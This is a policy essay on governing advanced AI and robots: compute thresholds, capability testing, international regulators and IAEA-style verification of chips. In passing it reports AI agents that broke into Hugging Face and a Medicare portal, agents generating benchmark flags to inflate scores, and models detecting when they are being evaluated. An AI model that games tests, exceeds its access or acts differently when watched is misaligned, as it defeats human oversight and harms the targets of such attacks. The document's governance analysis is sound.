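The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities, and the proxy gets worse with time because models need less compute to reach the same capability. The number of operations needed has fallen about threefold each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

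A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. But developers spend more on training each year, so the same threshold also covers more models, including many far from the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Reformers can therefore agree that a threshold is out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall, which is what Miotti expected of the thresholds in his treaty.

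The count also leaves out computation used after training. A trained model often does better if it can reason for longer or make more attempts, both of which take more computation. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens and a thousand times as many to write a million. Its training count is 3.6 × 10^25 operations in both cases.

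Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates another gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model is trained on them. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 operations and training the small model takes 6 × 10^23. Under the Commission's guidelines, both of these count, but the operations that trained the large model do not. The total is 8.6 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, although the small model may have gained many of the abilities of a model well above it. If the text is publicly accessible, the operations used to generate it do not count either.

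Lawmakers know about this gap. The version of New York's law the governor signed in December 2025 expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The final version defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Finally, the amount of computation used to train a model is the same whether one copy runs or a thousand. A regulator who knew only how much computation had gone into training OpenAI's agents could not have distinguished the group that attacked Hugging Face from a single agent.

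### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids these problems by measuring the ability itself. Testers can question a model about virology, have it attack a practice network, or compare how well people perform a task with and without its help. Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for helping with known types of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. Its testing report, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

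In that case the developer both wrote the threshold and decided whether its own model had crossed it. The American state laws largely allow this. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage, in certain ways, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. But each large developer chooses the thresholds it uses to assess that risk, and explains in its framework how it uses outside experts. Alternatively, governments can test the models. The UK AI Security Institute tests some before their release, and the Commission can now demand access to do the same. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that the field of outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent.

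Passing a test is stronger evidence of what a model can do than failing one is of what it can't. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has the ability. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and someone else may find a better approach after release. High scores can also mislead. If OpenAI's agents had submitted the ExploitGym flags they had learned to generate, their scores would have overstated their skill at the set tasks without showing that they could also break into a real company.

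Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), records more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

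This is more damaging to tests of behaviour than to tests of ability. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in use. A test of ability would go wrong in the same way only if the model deliberately performed worse than it could, and the 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did so. But a supervisor who relied on a low score would need some reason to think the model had performed as well as it could.

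### Small, modified and unreleased models

A hypothetical model with 2 billion parameters that is good only at designing toxins would take 1.2 × 10^22 operations to train on a trillion tokens, far below the European and American thresholds. Even a larger version might fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission excludes models that perform only a narrow set of tasks. Its examples include a weather model and a chess program, each trained with 10^24 operations.

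Both treaty drafts would cover the toxin model, but they would also cover many others. The 2025 draft, for example, would require approval for all eight of the widely used small models on which the European Commission partly based its 10^23 line. A capability threshold for toxin design would be far more precise, provided that someone thought to test for it. A supervisor could not test every small model in the world, so it would have to depend on developers to report what their models could do. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, combines the two approaches. It would require a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations and ban certain capabilities, such as escaping from a restricted environment, in models of any size.

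Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download and alter their parameters. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is more than 5 trillion tokens of further training. Removing its safeguards might take only 100 million tokens, or about 1/150,000 of the original compute. The American laws are stricter here because they add the original training compute to that of any later fine-tuning, but their heaviest duties fall only on companies with large revenues and so wouldn't apply to someone working at home.

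ControlAI would require a separate licence to build an application on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. That could work for identifiable companies, but it would not stop an anonymous user who already had the model's files, and a recall order could not retrieve copies from private computers. The supervisor can act most effectively before release, when it can have testers remove the safeguards and see what the model will then do. The AI Act already treats the possibility of removing safeguards as a factor that may affect systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

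Models that never leave their developer, such as the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal, are the hardest to cover with product rules. The EU's obligations apply to models on the market, and to models used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helped its developer with research would probably fall outside them. New York's law covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying it, and it requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Davis Polk.

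A compute threshold works comparatively well for unreleased models, because training a large model requires the same chips whether or not it is released. Both treaty drafts restrict training itself, so the restrictions would apply even to a model kept secret. Capability tests work only if the supervisor knows the model exists and can access it.

### Who gets to decide

A numerical threshold leaves officials little discretion over any particular model. To exempt a favoured company, they would have to dispute a calculation that others can repeat. But the threshold quickly becomes outdated, and whoever updates it comes under pressure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. If the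 Commission raised the threshold, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had listened to the experts or given way to the two governments.

The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it was still 10^25 in September. New York's legislators did change their test for large developers, which was originally based on spending on computation, and adopted California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

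A capability threshold stays relevant for longer than a computation threshold, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided is dangerous however little computation went into it. But someone has to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model and judge whether the result is close enough to the threshold to count. A company or government can pressure whoever makes any of these choices. The EU's wording adds another choice because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", a standard that changes as models improve. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge noted that this leaves the Commission broad leeway.

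The EU combines a compute threshold with case-by-case judgments of capability, and it limits what a company can gain by contesting its classification. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may submit evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and its safeguards do not count as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An international supervisor could copy this arrangement, but its staff would then decide individual cases about companies whose home governments might sit on its board.

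Treaty drafters could reduce some of the political pressure over the compute threshold by writing a schedule for lowering it into the treaty, for example by dividing it by three each year. Members would then not have to argue about it annually, as long as training methods improved at the expected rate. After another jump like the transformer, someone would again have to decide how far to lower the threshold.

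## Robots and the international rules that already cover them

The computation used to train a robot's software is a poor guide to how much harm the robot can do. The same model could control a 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres a second or a two-tonne car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, or about 79 joules for the humanoid and 193,000 for the car. The risk also depends on where the robot can go. A factory arm bolted to the floor inside a cage endangers only people who enter the cage, while a delivery robot can endanger anyone on the pavement. Greater autonomy adds to the risk when it means that nobody is watching, because a person who is watching can catch some of the robot's mistakes.

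Robots that share software also share its faults. In 2025, private fleets of driverless taxis in China and the United States reached a combined 8,000 vehicles, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Suppose 8,000 such cars ran the same program for ten hours a day each, and an update introduced a fault that caused a serious crash once in every 80,000 hours of driving. The fleet would then have about one serious crash a day. An engineer who tested the update in a single car for 1,000 hours would have only about a 1% chance of seeing the fault.

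A threshold for robots would have to combine these factors. A regulator might apply extra rules to any machine that exceeds a certain energy, works among the public with nobody able to step in, and shares its software with more than a thousand others. An update could also put a robot over the threshold years after its sale, for example by letting it work without a person watching.

### The levels of driving automation

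Carmakers and regulators already use a capability scale for one kind of robot, the autonomous car. The scale has five levels of automation, and The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) describes most of them.

| Level | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Drive, with some help from the system |
| 2 | Watch the traffic while the system drives |
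| 3 | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Nothing urgent, at least within limited areas |
| 5 | Nothing |

The most important step for a regulator is from Level 2 to Level 3, because the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car. A Level 4 car may be able to drive itself in one city but need a driver in the next, so a regulator has to approve the car and its operating area together.

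The scale leaves out weight and speed, so a heavy lorry and a small delivery cart can both be at Level 4. It also leaves out how well the system works. A level describes the job the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a system that does the job badly stays at the same level.

Shipping has a different scale, with four degrees (Morgan, 2026, *IMO Adopts MASS Code*). At Degree One, the crew is aboard and software helps them make decisions. At Degree Two, people elsewhere operate the ship but seafarers remain on board. At Degree Three, nobody is on board, and at Degree Four, the ship makes its own decisions. This scale mixes the crew's location with the machine's autonomy. A Degree Three ship still has a human controller on land, and its software may decide no more than a Degree One ship's does.

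China wants a third scale, for humanoid robots. In a draft guideline, its industry ministry calls for standard methods of grading what they can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A supervisor responsible for all robots could not assume that a Level 3 car, a Degree Three ship and a grade-three humanoid are equally capable or equally dangerous.

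### Cars, ships and aircraft

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, writes technical rules for vehicles under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Despite the commission's name, any UN member can take part. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. It held two votes because its members belong to two treaties. The 62 parties to a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China adopted the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for countries to recognise one another's approvals.

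The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. A country that objects does not have to apply the regulation, even if the others do. Under the 1998 agreement, WP.29 needs consensus, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). China is now drafting compulsory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that are more detailed than the global text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

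The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring cars in use and on a "safety case", the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer's main duties are to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human, submit its safety management to audits, fit each car with a data recorder, and keep reporting how the cars perform. WP.29 also has rules for how carmakers manage software updates.

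Mutual recognition requires a good deal of trust because national authorities grant the approvals. In January the Swiss delegate asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities applied to countries that merely receive approved cars. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have driverless cars on its roads because of another country's judgment, which its own officials might not be able to check.

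The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has moved more slowly. In May 2026 it adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, which has been available for voluntary use since 1 July. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment, and calls for safety comparable to that of a conventional ship. Until it becomes binding, the state where a ship is registered decides whether to use it.

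In civil aviation, ICAO's binding standards for remotely piloted aircraft cover international flights and leave domestic flights to national law. They require a licence for the remote pilot, a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft and a certificate for the operator. The operating standards have applied since 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. ICAO's founding treaty of 1944 also forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over a state without that state's special authorisation.

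ICAO relies on its members to punish violations. In October it described their enforcement of the "Rules of the Air" as "inconsistent", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026). Its Legal Committee proposed guidance for governments and a platform where they could notify one another of possible violations.

Neither organisation has settled who should pay when a machine with nobody at the controls causes an accident. The IMO's code keeps the ship's master responsible at all times, even if the master is on land. But *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an IMO review had found liability for autonomous decisions and the duties of remote operators unresolved. ICAO's Legal Committee had pilotless aircraft on its October agenda, though the law firm DAC Beachcroft noted that the work was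 not expressly aimed at a liability regime for autonomous aircraft.

### Standards for industrial and humanoid robots

No comparable intergovernmental body writes safety rules for factory robots or humanoids. The nearest equivalent is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO publishes voluntary standards, and private companies test products against them. In February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that a series of Dobot robots met the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025, the current standard for industrial robots. Those requirements include secure software updates.

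A standard like this has force only if someone requires it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said companies have no choice but to comply once customers or regulators demand certification, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

Humanoids fit poorly into the existing standards. Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safer, but it makes a robot that has to balance fall over. If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram humanoid drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, seven times the robot's kinetic energy at walking pace. ISO is therefore writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need constant balancing, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028.

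Manufacturers are developing humanoid robots while standards for them are still being drafted. China said in July that it had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total, and it wants the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units. Its draft guideline proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including a system of unique identifiers for individual robots. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and that cybersecurity and standards received less attention. That focus is too narrow for robots whose behaviour a software update can change overnight.

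### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts to draw up "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind it would be, according to the United Nations (2025). A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

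The convention's 128 members met in November to decide what to do with the report. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to keep developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

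Most governments want more than this. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross also want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

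Existing law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough for autonomous weapons. Those that think so can point out that the law applies to every weapon, however it selects its targets. Supporters of a new treaty reply that a commander cannot easily apply the rules without knowing which target the weapon will strike, or when. They also worry that nobody will be accountable for an unlawful killing.

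The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate largely to states that used this rule to prevent progress. The rule matters, but WP.29 also needed consensus for its 1998 agreement and got the votes of China and the United States. Carmakers gain from common rules because they can sell the same car in more countries, whereas a military power that expects to be good at building autonomous weapons would be giving up an expected advantage by accepting limits on them.

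Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Campaigners against anti-personnel mines bypassed the weapons convention in the 1990s and got their treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

### A humanoid with a foreign model

Suppose a warehouse in Brazil buys a humanoid robot from a Chinese manufacturer. The robot's own computer keeps it balanced, while a frontier model on servers in the United States decides what it does next. When someone comes too close, the model makes the robot crouch and then switch itself off. One night the model's developer releases a new version that switches the robot off without making it crouch first. The next morning the robot falls on a worker and breaks her leg.

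ISO is the international body most relevant to the robot, but its standard for balancing robots will not be ready until 2028. Even then, ISO will not investigate accidents or order recalls. WP.29, the IMO and ICAO have no role, because the robot is not a road vehicle, a ship or an aircraft. Brazil can apply its own law to the robot, and the worker can sue, though she may have to show which of two foreign companies was at fault.

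No international body has authority over the model, since the UN's scientific panel can only advise. Brazilian inspectors have no right to enter the developer's offices. The American state laws on frontier models address catastrophes far more serious than one broken leg. If the warehouse had been in the European Union and the model had been above the EU's compute threshold, the European Commission could have demanded access to the model.

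Neither covers the update. The manufacturer did not change the robot, and any certificate came from tests with the old version of the model. Rules on secure updates would keep out a forged update, but this one was genuine. The developer may have tested the new version thoroughly without knowing that anyone was using it to control a machine that falls when it loses power.

A carmaker under the WP.29 rules, by contrast, would have to show that the driving system as a whole was safe, then keep monitoring it for as long as the cars were in use. Regulators could impose the same duties on makers of humanoid robots without founding a new international organisation. A manufacturer would then have good reason to refuse any new version of the AI model until it had tested it in the robot, and to write this condition into its contract with the developer.

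### A body above the others, or links between them

A contract between two companies would not help with faults that affect several industries. The model in the warehouse might also control robots from ten other manufacturers and a few ships. Investigators in Brazil would know about one broken leg, and the IMO might hear of one odd manoeuvre at sea. Finding the common cause would require a shared incident register, a record of which machines use which version of a model, and a named official to call in each country. ICAO's proposed platform and China's robot identifiers are early examples of such measures. A coordinating committee for AI and robotics, like those scholars have proposed, could extend them.

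Links work only if there is a competent body at each end, and the hosted model currently has none. This is a good argument for an international body responsible for frontier models, but a weaker one for placing that body above ICAO or the IMO. In the warehouse case, the new body would need authority over the developer and a way to exchange information with ISO, but would have no reason to overrule ISO.

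A top-level body also would not necessarily produce rules faster. The IMO is taking until 2032 partly because its members want to try out the voluntary code first. The weapons talks are slow because powerful governments object to a treaty, and the same governments would have seats on the new body.

The strongest argument for a higher authority is that two supervisors could disagree. Suppose the model supervisor finds a dangerous flaw in a version that 8,000 driverless cars depend on, and orders the developer to withdraw that version at once. Vehicle regulators might consider a sudden shutdown in traffic more dangerous than the flaw, and somebody would have to decide quickly. But the two bodies could agree in advance that the model supervisor decides whether to withdraw a version and the vehicle regulators decide how the cars come to a safe stop first.

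## What powers the body would have, and how it would check compliance

Most published designs for a global AI body would not give it the legal power to order the immediate withdrawal of a dangerous model, as in the driverless-car example. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, proposed only a committee to coordinate the organisations that already work on AI and robotics. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, wanted an intergovernmental organisation that would start with non-binding standards and perhaps acquire stronger powers later. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA that would uphold a few prohibitions.

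More recent designs try to control something developers need. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes withholding advanced chips from countries that fall short of an agency's standards. Belfield contrasts this agency with one that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would register the interfaces through which customers reach powerful models. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most restrictive, as it aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

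| Design | Members | Scope | Powers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallach and Marchant | Governments, companies, campaign groups, research centres | AI and robotics | Gathers information, finds gaps, promotes good practice | Indirect, through courts, insurers, funders and journals |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | States, with experts from industry and universities | AI in general | Non-binding standards and recommendations | None at first |
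| Chesterman | States | Weaponised, uncontrollable or untraceable AI | Standards, information sharing, emergency coordination | Graduated, with the Security Council as a last resort |
| Trager and colleagues | States | Civilian AI | Certifies national regulation | Loss of certification |
| Belfield | US allies, probably without China | Frontier models | Standards, remote monitoring, later inspections | Denial of advanced chips |
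| Bayer | States, companies, researchers and civil society, convened by the EU | Catastrophic risks from frontier AI | Registers and certifies interfaces | Removal from the register, loss of access |
| 2025 draft agreement | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Training and research that could lead to superintelligence | Approves training, tracks chips, inspects | Economic sanctions, export controls, disruption of forbidden projects |

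### Powers and sanctions

Wallach and Marchant compared their committee to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing an instrument. The committee would collect information about existing schemes for governing AI, point out gaps and overlaps, and bring organisations together to deal with them. It would favour standards and codes of conduct over laws, because laws take much longer to revise.

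Breaking a voluntary code can still have consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceiving consumers if it ignores its own public commitments. A court may treat a widely accepted standard as the measure of reasonable care. Insurers can make the standard a condition of cover, and funders and journals can turn away researchers who break it. An insurer worried about claims might have made OpenAI isolate its agents properly before July 2026. But a government laboratory doesn't need insurance, and the FTC can't bring this kind of case against a company that has made no public commitments.

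Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought AI would probably need binding rules in the long run, because states have strong incentives to cheat and violations are hard to detect, but that states would not accept such rules yet. An informal body could start quickly and make its rules binding later, as a provisional trade agreement of the 1940s eventually grew into the World Trade Organization. They wanted it to start before governments adopted conflicting policies that would be politically difficult to undo. The European and American laws now in force differ, so an informal body founded today would have to reconcile them as well as shape new ones.

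Chesterman's proposed agency would rest on a bargain like the one behind the IAEA, whose founders offered states without nuclear weapons access to civilian technology if they accepted limits on its use. The AI agency would help spread the benefits of AI among states that respected a few "red lines". Those states would not build weapons that lack meaningful human control or systems that might become uncontrollable, and they would not let anyone deploy a system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The traceability rule might have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers sooner.

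States would also warn the agency of emergencies. They agreed to notify the IAEA of serious nuclear accidents only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet Union was slow to disclose. Chesterman expected the first real AI emergency to produce a similar duty, if states had not already accepted one.

The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would examine governments, much as ICAO does in aviation, and certify those that regulate their AI developers properly. The agency that Belfield proposes would also monitor companies and data centres directly, as the IAEA monitors reactors, though he regards the two approaches as points on a spectrum. Certification is less intrusive and leaves trade secrets with the national regulator. But it works only if the regulator is honest. An audit of a country's AI regulator would probably not reveal a training run that the country's government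 had ordered and kept secret.

Denying chips to states would give Belfield's agency a sanction that does not depend on the Security Council. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards, and Belfield proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would do the same for large quantities of advanced AI chips. A state could not rely on its stockpile for long, because chips soon become outdated. Only a few companies, all in the United States and allied countries, can make the chips and the machines that produce them.

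Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to found, but one of the two leading AI powers would go uninspected and have even more reason to develop its own chips. Denying a country chips also does not fully prevent it from building advanced AI. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that rivalled leading American ones despite severe export restrictions.

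Bayer focuses on a different bottleneck, the API. Many customers use powerful models through this interface, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Developers can already cut off customers who break their terms. Bayer would add a central register of APIs for high-risk models, with its own internet domain, and remove providers that broke the rules. Two crisis units could meet within hours. Bayer acknowledges that a register of public interfaces would miss models that developers run only for themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were of this kind.

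The 2025 draft agreement would cover such models, because it regulates training. A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to submit all its code and data, and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would go to the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during training. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. The parties would also ban research into more efficient training methods and enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers.

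The drafters propose these powers because they believe a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. A government that considers this unlikely may object that a French or Indian company would need permission from two foreign powers to train a medium-sized model.

### How the IAEA checks a state

The IAEA's inspectors start with a state's own account of its nuclear material and check whether it is correct and complete, rather than searching the country for bombs.

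1. Declaration. The state lists the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and exact location, and reports any changes.
2. Accounting. The agency's analysts work out how much material each facility should have and compare this with what it does have.
3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened or moved anything.
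4. Inspection. Inspectors visit to count items, measure samples of the material and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.
5. Report to the Board. The Board of Governors decides whether what the inspectors found amounts to a breach of the state's obligations.
6. Referral. The Board reports a breach to the Security Council.

The accounting step uses a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

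A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100 should end the year with 520. If inspectors measure 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. That may be a measurement error, since an error of 1% on 520 kilograms is 5.2 kilograms. But the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so at a large plant an innocent error and a serious theft can be hard to tell apart. Seals and cameras help inspectors distinguish them.

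Analysts also compare the state's declarations and the inspectors' findings with outside information, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. A state that wants to hide something therefore has to make all three agree. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes much of the system's success to this overlap between sources.

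The IAEA's safeguards took time to develop. The first ones covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on the model for today's comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. The agency is still small. Chesterman put its budget at about $700 million and its staff at around 2,500, less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department.

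### What would take the place of nuclear material

Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. For nuclear material, the obvious candidate is the AI chip, which is expensive, hard to make and necessary for training frontier models. The table extends the comparison to all six steps.

| IAEA step | Counterpart for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A list of the chips, servers and other equipment in each data centre | No international body can compel companies to submit one |
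| Accounting | A record of what the chips did, hour by hour | Inspectors must confirm that the record is true |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras in data centres and tamper-evident hardware | The hardware needs more research |
| Inspection | Visits to count chips and interview staff | Inspectors cannot see a computation |
| Report to the Board | A report to the new body's governing board | The board's members may include the state at fault |
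| Referral | A complaint to the Security Council, or denial of chips | The United States and China have vetoes in the Council |

Krawec rated the feasibility of hardware declarations as low for now, because nobody has the authority to demand them. The IAEA has a scheme under which states report more than they have to, and Krawec suggested that AI developers might in the meantime do the same with incidents, audits and the results of attempts to make their models misbehave. She rated this as moderately feasible, because it depends on companies being willing.

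Inspectors have to account for how chips' computing time is used, as well as for the chips themselves. Plutonium diverted to a bomb leaves a gap in the stock, but a chip can take part in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, so counting the chips would not show what they were used for.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the term "compute accounting" for a method in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. As a rough calculation, 10,000 H100 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At half the chips' peak speed, a training run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the 2025 draft agreement, takes about 562,000 chip-hours, or 2.6% of the total. To rule out such a run, inspectors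 would have to account for more than 97% of the chip-hours.

The task would also get harder over time. If the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the tolerable gap in the record would shrink from 2.6% to less than 1% after one year and about 0.3% after two. This is why the agreement was drafted to restrict research as well as chips.

### What an inspector could see in a data centre

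An inspector in a data centre could count the chips, read their serial numbers, trace the cables that connect them and measure how much power they use. She could also install cameras to check that no chips left the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and classed physical inspection as ready to use. But the inspector could not see whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

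High power use over a long period can be a sign of a large training run, but climate simulations also use a lot of electricity for a long time. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity does better. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it. Even without deception, that error rate could leave inspectors with many false alarms to investigate. If one job in a hundred were secret training and the software misjudged 5% of jobs of either kind, out of 10,000 jobs it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

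Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether they got the same results. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart said would be difficult to achieve. They thought it more promising to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers, but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

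People may be easier to check than machines. The 2025 draft agreement estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research. Inspectors could interview some of them, and a whistleblower could reveal a secret project that no measurement had detected. Interviews and whistleblowing would work less well in a country where whistleblowers risk prison.

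Companies will worry about their trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. Belfield would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres, where they would check only that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. The 2025 draft agreement would let inspectors see all the training code and data but forbid them to remove any storage device, though an expert could still remember a good idea.

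### Tracking and metering chips

Visits to known data centres are of little use if a state has secret ones. Belfield proposed a register that would follow each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. He and his colleagues estimated that advanced chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the register would not need to cover the chips in phones or washing machines. Ansari expected that a register could be built soon, with some engineering work but no basic research.

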